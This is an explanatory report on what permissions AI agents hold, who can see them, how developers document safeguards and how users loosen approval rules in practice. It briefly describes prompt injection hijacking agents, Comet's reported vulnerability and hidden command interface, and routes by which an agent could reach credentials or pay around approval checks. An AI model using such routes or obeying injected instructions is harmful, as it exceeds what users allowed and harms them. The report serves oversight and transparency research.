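# Reporting requirements and transparency gaps for AI agent permissions

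## What permissions do AI agents hold, and who is in a position to know?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code, with limited human involvement. An agent can send a message that a chatbot would only draft for its user to send. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls language models copilots and agents autopilots. Individuals and companies now give agents access to mailboxes, payment cards, source code and internal business systems. No law or standard requires anyone to report this access systematically, so there are no reliable public answers to basic questions such as how many agents can spend money or delete files.

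A permission is something an agent is technically and formally able to do in a system, such as read a file, overwrite it or spend money. The agent uses a permission through a credential, which is a key, token or account. An approval rule is the setting that determines which actions need a person's consent before the agent takes them. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. The deployer is whoever puts an agent to work and grants it permissions, which could be a bank running thousands of agents or one person with a phone.

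Permissions and approval rules are easy to confuse, especially when product menus mislabel them. In ChatGPT, the settings labelled "Permissions" are approval rules. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that they determine when ChatGPT asks before using a connected app, and that changing them does not revoke access the user has already granted. Someone who switches from "Allow all actions" to "Always ask" will see more prompts, but ChatGPT will keep the same access to a connected mailbox until the user disconnects the account.

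### A consumer agent, worked through

OpenAI's dots are a convenient example because so many people can now have one. A dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations, on its own computer in the cloud. OpenAI launched dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them to the $20 tier on December 2. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, puts the number of apps a dot can connect to at more than 4,000.

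When a user in the United States connects an email account, lets the dot use its browser and sets up a way to pay, the user is the deployer and OpenAI is the developer.

The dot can read the user's mail and pages on any website where the user has signed it in. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user types the password into a secure form that sends it straight to the remote browser, and the model never sees it. Since December 2, the user can also approve a login saved in a password manager. The dot stays signed in across visits until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security-news article based on OpenAI's help pages. Reading is also the hardest thing to undo, because disconnecting the mailbox or clearing the browser's cookies stops future access but does not erase what the dot has already taken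 in. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories".

Depending on the app, an agent in ChatGPT may also make changes, such as sending messages, editing or deleting records, or altering sharing settings. In August, before dots launched, OpenAI's approval rules for connected apps ranged from asking before every read to never asking. The account-wide menu did not include the most permissive option, though users could sometimes choose it for a single app. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two additional controls for dots: "Custom Rules", in which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Anthropic lets users of its Chrome extension approve all of Claude's actions on a given site, but the extension still asks before downloading a file. Whether a change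 can be undone depends on the service. Many file stores keep old versions that can be restored after a bad edit, but a sent email cannot be taken back.

Spending has the tightest controls. ChatGPT Wallet gives the dot a payment token in place of the card number. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. If the purchase goes wrong, the user can fall back on a refund or a card dispute. Steele also reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. For the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password, OpenAI requires the user to take over.

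Delegation is the least clear item. A dot passes things along in at least two ways. When ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may share relevant parts of the conversation with the app's provider, who handles them under its own terms, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. Nobody can take that information back once it is shared. Forlini also reported that since November, OpenAI has routed different dot tasks to different underlying models to save computing power. The user grants access to "a dot", but the model using that access may change from one day to the next, and a record that names only the product would not show which model used it.

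### Granted, reachable and used

Discussions of agent access often run together three quantities that can differ enormously:

- **Permissions granted** are what somebody deliberately gave the agent.
- **Permissions reachable** are everything the agent could technically do from where it stands, including through credentials it comes across.
- **Permissions used** are what the agent actually did.

Our user gave the dot permission to read and send mail, but that permission can let it do much more. Banks, shops and employers email password-reset links and login codes, and people email themselves passwords. OpenAI hides a password that the user enters in the secure form, but Xcelcor notes that this protection does not cover a password in a document or pasted into the chat. An agent that can read a credential can, in principle, use it, and whoever connected the mailbox probably never realized they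 were allowing that.

OpenAI's rule that users must change passwords themselves closes off the most obvious route. The reset link is still in the inbox, but a restriction in OpenAI's product stops the dot from using it. Another developer's agent, connected to the same mailbox, might have no such restriction.

Spending controls have a similar gap. The fingerprint check applies to ChatGPT Wallet, so if the dot is signed in to a shop that already has the user's card on file, it could presumably place an order there without the check. OpenAI says it designed ChatGPT to ask for confirmation in the chat before making a payment through the browser, which is a real safeguard but weaker than a fingerprint check.

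What data an agent can reach is even harder to work out in companies. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers agents that employees build for shared work, it depends in practice on the permissions in the source system, the scope of each app, the connectors that administrators have switched on and how the agent authenticates. These settings are kept in different places and often managed by different people. OpenAI also warns that an administrator who restricts what an agent may do in a connected app does not necessarily restrict what it can retrieve from a synced copy of the same data.

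Use is normally the smallest of the three. An agent with access to ten years of mail may open four messages to find a delivery date. A count of permissions granted will therefore overstate what agents routinely do, and it may well understate the damage one of them could do if something went wrong.

### Who sees what

The table gives a rough picture for a product like dots.

| Who | Granted | Reachable | Used |
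|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes, across several settings menus | Mostly guesswork | Yes, task by task |
| Employer as deployer | Partly, depending on its plan | Only by testing | Partly, through activity logs |
| Developer | Its own side of each connection | In part | Much of it, for its own agents |
| Service acted upon | Its own side of each connection | Within its own systems | Only what happens on its own site |
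| Regulator | What companies hand over | What companies hand over | What companies hand over |
| Public | What the product allows in general | Occasional demonstrations | Almost nothing |

Users can see more than one might expect. Dots have an Activity view that lists each task and the steps the dot took. But permissions are spread across separate menus for websites, passwords and connected apps, and the outside services may keep their own controls for unlinking an account. A diligent user could list every permission granted to one agent. Doing the same for a dot, a browser extension and a coding tool would take an afternoon, and the list would be out of date once the user granted another permission.

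How much an employer can see depends partly on its ChatGPT plan. On the Business plan, administrators decide which apps are available but do not automatically see members' private conversations. On the Enterprise plan, OpenAI says authorised administrators may get records of requests that ChatGPT sent to apps and of when people connected and disconnected accounts. An employer can also become a deployer without actively choosing to, because dots have been available by default in eligible Enterprise workspaces since November 18 unless an administrator opts out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

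OpenAI runs the dot's computer and browser, so it is in the best position to observe use. But it sees only its own agents, and it cannot tell from the outside everything that a login unlocks at a bank or a hospital. It also deliberately limits its own view. In a scheme it has previewed for customers who build on its models, automated systems would review content for safety, and OpenAI would see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chose to share more. Customers asked for this protection and have good reasons to want it, but it means that it is not safe to assume the developer can always check.

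Website operators know little about what a visiting agent is permitted to do. ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests cryptographically, so a shop can verify that a visit came from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* lists three headers for this purpose: the signature, a description of what it covers and the sender's address. None of them states what the user has allowed the agent to do, so the shop can block or allow the visit but can't check whether the user approved the order. Some proposals for agent identifiers (checkable labels attached to an agent) aim to fill this gap.

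Regulators depend heavily on what companies give them. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* reports that on December 2 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said OpenAI had agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme for dots. The article adds that the regulator had used almost the same words about Meta's rival assistant Muse a week earlier, and calls the scheme "lighter than it sounds".

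The public has help pages, which supplied most of the details above. They describe what any dot could be given, but not what dots hold in aggregate. Outside researchers have tried to find out more. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue hosted at MIT, records how much autonomy OpenAI's earlier agent had and notes that in some cases it could carry on if the user didn't answer its request for feedback. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* looked at the same company's agent and left open which permissions it needed and how it managed them.

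In principle, someone could partly pool these views. But the pieces are in the logs of competing companies, and privacy promises rightly keep some of them apart. What an agent can reach also isn't written down anywhere, so someone has to work it out by testing.

### Three forms of reporting

Proposals to improve matters tend to ask for one of three things, and road traffic offers a decent analogy for each.

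A standing record is a list, like a vehicle register, of which agents exist, what permissions they hold and who is responsible for them. Somebody has to keep it current. A company, for example, might keep an inventory of its own agents. Standing records are suited to tracking which permissions agents have been granted, but they can quickly go out of date because a grant takes seconds to change.

A periodic report gives aggregate figures, much like annual mileage statistics. OpenAI could report quarterly on how many dots have a mailbox connected, what share of users choose the loosest approval rule, or how often people reject a purchase at the final screen. These figures would describe use across millions of agents without exposing anyone's mail, but they would not reveal an individual deployment that ought to worry people.

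An event report describes a particular failure after it happens. It will often be the first evidence that an agent could reach something, because nobody had thought to test that path. It depends on someone noticing the failure and being willing, or obliged, to report it.

Outsiders want this information partly for security. A web page or an email can contain hidden instructions meant to trick an agent into doing something its user never asked for, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI says its defences reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. If an attack gets through, the damage depends on what the agent can reach, which makes permissions a matter of interest to banks, insurers and anyone who shares a system with an agent. (A detailed public list would interest attackers too, so there is a case for giving different readers different amounts of detail.)

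Accountability is another reason to record an agent's permissions. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. This raises questions about which platforms the agent may use, when it must check back, whether it may hand work to other agents, and who is liable if someone gets hurt. Liability is hard to assign fairly without a record of what the user allowed.

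The remaining reason is that permissions affect how good behaviour should be interpreted. Suppose OpenAI announced that no dot had ever made an improper bank transfer. OpenAI makes users carry out transfers themselves, so that record would mostly reflect the block and would be little evidence of how the model would behave without it. A clean record on email would be more informative, because dots can send email. But interpreting it would still require knowing how many dots had a mailbox connected, how many had to ask before sending, and how often they were in a position to send something they shouldn't, which is the exposure figure needed to calculate an incident rate.

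## What do developers publish about their agents' access and safeguards?

Most of what outsiders know about agents' permissions comes from documents that developers choose to publish, such as help pages, security overviews and system cards, in which a developer describes a model or product and the tests it ran. The most systematic comparison of these documents is the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for the same facts about 30 prominent agents and recorded any gaps. They found that developers explain what their agents can do far better than they explain how they restrict or test them.

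### How 95 candidates became 30 agents

The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to list significant agents, compared the results with other catalogues and consulted two experts on Chinese AI, which gave them 95 candidates. To count as an agent, a product had to do most of a task independently, choose its own tools, make at least three tool calls unaided and be able to change things on a computer. To be included, it also had to be significant, which could mean 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer prominent in AI safety initiatives. The public also had to be able to use it off the shelf for general work. Claude Code qualified because people can use it for general tasks by way of code.

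The final selection has 30 products. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent, five are browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, and 13 are enterprise platforms where companies build their own agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. The entries describe what was public on December 31, 2025.

Each agent has 45 fields, four of which only record why it qualified. Seven of the paper's authors divided the fields among themselves, and each filled in their share for all 30 agents so that one person's standard applied to each field. A second annotator reviewed all 1,350 entries, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They also had GPT-5.2 search the web to find mistakes in the entries, and a person checked its suggestions. The annotators wrote "None found" where they found no public information, and "None" only where they had confirmed that something did not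 exist.

Staufer and colleagues sent all the companies their draft entries on December 12, 2025, and gave them until January 11 to comment. Only 23% had responded by publication, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. So most of the "None found" entries reflect a careful outside search that the company neither confirmed nor corrected.

### The main gaps

Eight fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), the risks the developer evaluated, the results of its safety tests, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across 30 agents, or 56%. Only about 8% of entries in the other fields were blank, though many of those fields, such as the product's website, are easy to fill in. Enterprise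 platforms had the highest share of missing safety entries (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat assistants (44%). Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer each had information in one.

The figure of 135 slightly overstates how much information is missing. It counts the incidents field as blank for the 22 agents with no incidents known to the annotators, but these agents may not have had any. If we drop that field, a little over half of the remaining entries are still blank, so the conclusion holds.

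The totals have also changed. A February 2026 press release from the University of Cambridge, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, listed 198 of the 1,350 entries as blank, while the paper now lists 227. The number of agents with known incidents or security concerns rose from five in the press release to eight in the paper. Differences of a few points between types of agent therefore mean little.

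In the paper's main count, only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 agents operated at "frontier levels of autonomy", and only these four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

The count of four products with their own system cards seems too high. One of the paper's case studies says only two systems have a dedicated card, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and the second is not listed under that name among the 30 products. In an appendix, Staufer and colleagues include a sample entry for Claude Code that relies on the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is about the underlying model, although it has a section on agentic misuse. Whether the correct count is four or lower, the great majority of these products had no safety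 document of their own.

The researchers also found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default for telling users or third parties that they are AI, so someone who receives an email from one of these agents has no published commitment to rely on. The paper summarises this as most agents not disclosing their AI nature, which goes a little further than the evidence, because nobody tested what the agents do. An agent could identify itself as an AI in every email even if its developer never documented that behaviour.

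### What the entries reveal about permissions

None of the 45 fields asks directly what permissions an agent holds, but seven areas come close.

| Area | What Staufer and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Action space (what the agent can do) | All 5 browser agents click, type and navigate; 8 of 13 enterprise platforms work through customer databases; 4 agents edit files and run terminal commands |
| Component access (whether outsiders can inspect the parts) | 23 products are fully closed; 7 publish the code of the framework around the model |
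| User approval | 3 coding agents ask before sensitive steps such as file edits and commands; 4 browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments |
| Monitoring | 10 agents show detailed traces of their actions; 6 show summarised reasoning; 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit |
| Emergency stop | 20 agents have a documented way to pause or stop; 4 have none despite running autonomously |
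| Sandboxing | 9 agents have documented sandboxing or run on a virtual machine |
| Identification to websites | 7 developers publish stable labels and address ranges; 6 agents resemble ordinary Chrome traffic; 1 signs its requests |

Most rows don't add up to 30, because the paper picks out patterns instead of sorting every agent into a category.

The action-space entries are short and cover only the actions an agent starts with. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting outside tools to a model. These agents have no fixed list of actions, because each tool a deployer connects adds more. Claude Code's entry reads, in full, "File system, bash commands, MCP". Bash is a command line, so the entry covers much of what a programmer can do on a computer, but it does not distinguish editing a file from deleting it, or a harmless command from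 a destructive one.

Outsiders could learn more from open code, since anyone who can read an agent's framework can, in principle, see which tools it calls and where it stops to ask for approval. For open-source agents, the annotators read the documentation and introductory files but not the code. Even a full reading of the code would not show what access a particular deployer has granted.

The approval entries are more useful, but they mostly describe default settings, and only the deployer knows the current ones. Claude Code requests approval before it runs commands, edits files or reads outside its starting folder, but a user can turn on an auto-approve mode that lets it take several steps without asking. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, requires approval by default when a company sets up an agent, but agents that start automatically can work in the background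 without it.

The Index uses "monitoring" mostly to mean what the user can see. A trace in the sidebar, for example, helps only that user. For many enterprise agents, the researchers could not tell from public documents whether anyone can follow individual runs.

Four products in the paper have no documented emergency stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate and n8n, a workflow tool. They may still have undocumented stop controls. IBM's and n8n's products are also on the paper's list of platforms whose agents can start from an event, such as a new email, and finish the task without human involvement, which is when a stop control matters most. On some enterprise platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, which a company may hesitate to do when only one agent misbehaves.

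Of these fields, sandboxing comes closest to describing what an agent has permission to access. Claude Code, for instance, can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders, which rules out accidental changes to files elsewhere. Few products offer an equivalent. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe guardrails that a customer can set up but no sandboxing or other containment.

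ChatGPT Agent was the only product that identified its requests with a cryptographic signature. Six others used browser labels and home or local internet addresses that made them look like a person using Chrome. The researchers found no clear statement for 16 of the 30 agents about how they behave on the web, including whether they respect robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay out of certain pages.

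### One product's access: Perplexity's Comet

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025. It advertises Comet for "everything that can be delegated, from wrangling inboxes to ordering groceries", and for keeping on top of finances. Prospective users would want to understand Comet's permissions before letting it handle their email, shopping and money.

The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry describes some safeguards in Perplexity's browser. The window changes tint while the agent works, a sidebar lists its actions, and the user can pause or stop it at any time. Perplexity also has defences against prompt injection and runs a programme for reporting vulnerabilities.

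Comet's entry, however, describes the action space only as "Actions in the browser". If someone has signed in to their email, bank and work accounts, that could include nearly anything they can do in that browser. Readers can't tell from the entry whether Comet can use saved passwords, open banking pages or place an order with a stored card. The annotators found no published information about sandboxing, no safety test results and no third-party testing.

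One source marks user approval for Comet "Not applicable" and reports finding no situation in which Comet asked for it. *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, an article from India's accountancy institute, ICAI, reports that after an update, users can require explicit permission before Comet logs in or completes a purchase. Both could be true of different versions or settings, but they don't give buyers a clear answer on something as basic as whether the agent asks before spending money.

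The entry describes Comet's action space as "Actions in the browser," but under known incidents it lists scrutiny of a hidden MCP interface that could run commands on the user's computer, outside the browser. The annotators had recorded what was documented, and the documentation did not cover this access. The browser company Brave separately found that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection from web pages.

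ChatGPT Agent is an example of better documentation. According to the AI Agent Index, it ran on a remote computer hosted by OpenAI, with a terminal that had limited network access, and needed the user's input to check out a shopping cart. Its system card covered topics including jailbreaks, prompt injection, and biological and cyber risks, and an outside organisation, SecureBio, ran some of the biological tests. This information is useful, but the system card's topics mostly concern what the agent might do wrong. A developer could cover all of them without listing which accounts an agent can access or what it can change in them.

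### Why the two editions are not a trend

Comparing the Index with its predecessor may not reliably show progress, because the two cover different numbers of agents and describe safety documents differently. The predecessor, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 agents as of December 31, 2024, with 33 fields for each. It found a published safety policy for 13 of them, or 19%. A year later, 15 of the 30 agents in the Index had an AI safety framework, or 50%.

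Most of that change could come from differences between the samples. Eighteen of the 67 earlier systems were academic projects, while the 2025 selection rules favour products from large or prominent companies, which were already the ones publishing safety tests in 2024. Differences between the samples can also produce an apparent decline. In 2024, 49% of systems had released their code, against 23% of products with an open-source framework in 2025. But 16 of the 18 academic projects had released code, and without those 18 projects the 2024 figure falls to 35%. Even then, the comparison is inexact because the two editions defined openness slightly differently.

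The questions also changed, with only nine fields carried over unaltered, 16 reworked and 16 new. The 2024 edition had no separate field for user approval or sandboxing, so the two editions can't be compared on two of the points most relevant to permissions. Response rates fell from 36% to 23%, and Staufer and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the academic groups, which had often replied. To measure a trend, somebody would have to ask the 2025 questions about the same products again.

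### How much weight the Index can bear

The researchers read public documents and tried demos where they could, but they did not test how any agent behaves. The Index therefore repeats any errors in a developer's help page about when an agent asks for approval, and it leaves out even excellent safety tests if the developer kept the results private. The search may also have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. Only one of the Chinese developers had a published safety framework, but the Index notes that these developers may be doing more than they publish.

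A filled field can also contain very little. Entries that aren't blank average 14 words, and "Actions in the browser" counts as information. Casper and colleagues refused to turn their index into a scorecard partly because they worried that developers would game it with perfunctory disclosures. Counting blank fields is seriously limited as a measure of transparency about permissions, because it shows whether a developer has published anything on a subject, not whether a reader could work out from that material what the agent can do.

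The Index's biggest limit for studying permissions is that it describes products, not deployments. For agent-building platforms, the annotators recorded the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. This is sensible for a catalogue, but it gives an upper limit on what the platform's agents can do. A bank might use the same platform for an agent that only reads holiday requests. Finding out what access deployers actually grant requires usage data, which product pages don't provide. The Index also excludes systems that companies use only internally, which it describes as "much more opaque".

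### The developers' side

Developers have reasonable replies to some of this. Nearly all of these agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a company that tests a model thoroughly and publishes the results has covered something that many products share. This uses testers' time more efficiently than writing 30 overlapping reports. Staufer, the lead author, responds in the University of Cambridge release that behaviour critical to safety emerges from "the planning, tools, memory, and policies of the agent itself". Staufer is clearly right about permissions, at least. A model has no permissions until somebody connects it to something, so its system card cannot list an agent's permissions.

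Enterprise vendors don't know what their customers will connect to their agents. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on HubSpot's platform as a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor the customer can fully see the other's part. But HubSpot can still publish which permissions it offers, what the defaults are and how to stop an agent. Enterprise vendors instead tend to publish evidence that they comply with general security standards. Only five of the 30 products had no documented compliance standard. An audit under SOC 2, a common standard for how companies protect customer data, is useful, but it assesses the company and gives a buyer very little information about whether the agent can delete a customer record.

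Security is a better reason not to publish, since a precise description of an agent's access and safeguards would help attackers. The researchers considered a similar risk and limited the Index to information that was already public. HubSpot paid for a penetration test, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. It published neither the method nor the results, though it would be odd to demand that a company publish a flaw it hasn't fixed.

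This argument justifies withholding much less than developers currently leave out. Attackers gain almost nothing from learning that an agent asks before it pays, can write only to one folder, or has a stop button, and they could find this out by signing up. Users need these facts before they connect a mailbox. Anthropic published something in every safety field for Claude Code, so at least one large developer evidently thought the risk was tolerable.

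### Has documentation improved in 2026?

The Index stops at the end of 2025, so it cannot show whether the agent system cards of 2026 disclose more about access. One encouraging sign is that OpenAI's documents for dots give considerably more detail on passwords, purchases and approvals than the Index has for ChatGPT Agent. However, users have to piece that detail together from help pages and announcements. OpenAI is also only one developer, and was already among the better ones at disclosure, so its documents don't show whether the vendors with the most blank entries in the Index have improved.

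Such pages can still be vague. According to OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent, the agent will pause for clarification or confirmation "when needed", but that phrase alone doesn't establish whether it will pause before sending an email.

Access documentation also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI has marked its 2025 launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, as outdated, so the Index's entry on ChatGPT Agent describes arrangements that OpenAI has since changed. The researchers archived the web pages they linked, so readers can still check what developers were telling users at the end of 2025. For any later date, readers can check only if someone saved the page.

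## How much access do agents receive in practice?

The best evidence on what people let agents do comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic has twice published figures on how users set their approval rules. Many users loosen the rules, and experienced users do so more often. Nobody has published comparable figures for agents' access to mailboxes, payment cards or company databases, so researchers have had to count the tools that agents can connect to, or ask organisations which agents they believe they are running.

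### Approval rules in Claude Code

Manual approval was Claude Code's default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how often users switched to auto-approve, using interactive sessions from people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

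Anthropic interprets the rise as a steady build-up of trust. That is plausible, but the heaviest users may also have been more permissive from the start. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had been unusually keen, starting about five a day.

Experienced users also interrupt Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.) The company takes this as a sign of active monitoring, in which people intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions show users managing the quality of the work, but they don't show that users were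 monitoring Claude's access.

Claude also often stops on its own, and 12% of those stops were to request missing credentials, tokens or access. Users may therefore grant some access partway through a task, when they mostly want the task finished. The figure doesn't show how often users granted these requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule that let Claude run certain shell commands without asking. Such a rule can be narrow, for example covering only the command that runs a project's tests. But a rule that allows any command starting with "python" lets the agent run any Python program it writes, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

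Anthropic reports figures of 43% for broad rules of this kind and 5% for rules that allow any shell command. Its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly half had given Claude almost unrestricted access to the command line. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about a quarter of all active users had done so. Either share is large for a product that asked permission for everything by default.

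Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests they may have approved some prompts without reading them, though nearly all the requests could also have been harmless. Anthropic published this data to argue for replacing the prompts, so it had a reason to choose figures that made manual approval look weak.

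The two publications do not establish a trend, because "full auto-approve" in February and "bypass" in June are different measures, and the February figures cover only recent sign-ups. However, the company reports that the share of users with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Since August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. In auto mode, an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those it rates as risky. Any later count of sessions without human approval will therefore jump, even if users' trust in Claude hasn't changed.

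A single setting also captures people's decisions only roughly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners based on interviews and a follow-up survey, found that permission decisions depend on the action's scope and risk, the task and the environment. How closely people then watch the agent depends partly on time and fatigue.

### What agents did with their access

The February study also covered agents that other companies build on Claude through its public API. Anthropic sampled 998,481 of these agents' tool calls, which are single requests by the model to use a tool, and had Claude classify each one from its context. By this estimate, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a human involved in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

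The 80% figure combines restricted permissions with human approval and other safeguards, so it doesn't show how many agents had limited access. The human-involvement figure is probably too high as a measure of oversight, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The figure may also miss some oversight, since a customer might review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also can't tell whether a trade that Claude ordered went through or was part of a simulation.

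The 0.8% figure is the share of actions that were irreversible, not the share of agents able to take irreversible actions, which could be far higher. An agent that makes 500 small file edits and then sends one email adds 500 reversible calls and only one irreversible call to the pool from which the sample was drawn. If an agent is permitted to delete a database but never does, the figure doesn't reflect that permission.

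Two other developer studies measure how much work people hand over to agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions. That work often needs access to live systems, but the session categories don't show which ones. The study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which is likely to have the least supervision.

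*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports that weekly active users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. In the week before June 11, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool. The share of active users who invoked a "skill", a reusable set of instructions that may come bundled with connections to other apps, rose from 5.4% in March to 26.6% in June. Skill use is the paper's closest measure of access, but it is a loose one, because a skill can be just a team's style guide.

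Close supervision still looks feasible for most Codex users outside OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues found that roughly two-thirds of them never ran two tasks at once that week.

### Counting the tools agents connect to

Usage studies cover one developer at a time and rarely report what the agent was allowed to do. For example, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) covers Perplexity's browser agent. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that such studies list the sites the agent visits most, such as google.com, without making clear which actions it could take there.

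Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, counted tools instead. Many agents reach outside services through MCP servers, which are small programs that offer agents one or more tools. Stein searched GitHub and the Smithery registry for public servers and found 19,388, offering 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A Claude model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that help with reasoning, and "action" tools that change something. Human checkers agreed with 81% of its labels.

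Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because of tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a shift this large, and Stein found a similar one, from 21% to 71%, among tools from registered companies.

Download figures are only a rough measure of how much agents used these tools. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, which count installations, and a developer may install the same server on every new machine. The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so someone who installs a calendar server only to check appointments is also counted as using its tool for deleting them. Downloads exclude remotely hosted servers and the ready-made connectors in chat apps, which an ordinary user would probably use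 to connect a mailbox. Stein accepts that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

The number of public servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein developed the monitoring with the Bank of England, and the count gives financial regulators useful early warning. But they can't tell from it how many agents have access to a funded account, or whether any of those agents has bought anything. The count also gets harder to interpret as general-purpose tools spread, because the same browser tool could be used to check the weather or to transfer money.

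*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that 81.5% of 254 public database servers request more authority than their code needs. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 live remote servers and found that 40.55% offered their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers in the study's sample appeared to be tests or demonstrations, so the percentage overstates how much sensitive data is exposed.

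Some developers also keep their agents' settings in public code repositories. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using these files to compare projects that give agents high autonomy with projects that supervise them closely. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) tried to read permissions from such files and found declared boundaries in only 31 of 6,145 files. The researchers describe their parser as fragile, so it may have missed some. The product's defaults, or settings that developers keep elsewhere, may also still limit an agent whose file declares no boundaries.

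### Can organisations list their own agents?

An employer can look for agents on its own machines by checking for their configuration files. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) explains that these files reveal an installed agent even when it isn't running, which makes them one of the few ways to find unused permissions. Local MCP servers run with the permissions of the user's account, so an IT department that finds one should assume, until it checks, that the agent can reach much of what the employee can.

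Surveys suggest that many organisations have lost track of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 and found that 82% of organisations had agents they hadn't known about, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. Token Security, a security company, commissioned the survey. The figure is a share of organisations, so a firm with one forgotten test agent counts the same as a firm with a hundred agents in its customer database.

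*The State of AI 2026* (Osterman Research, 2026), a survey of 750 respondents for the software vendor AvePoint, gives a less alarming picture. The share of organisations that did not know whether employees were using unsanctioned generative AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. Some of that rise could reflect a loss of control, and some could reflect managers becoming more honest about what they can't see. The question covers chatbots as well as agents. Neither survey's headline figure comes from comparing an organisation's own list of AI tools with what is on its systems, which would show how much the organisation is missing.

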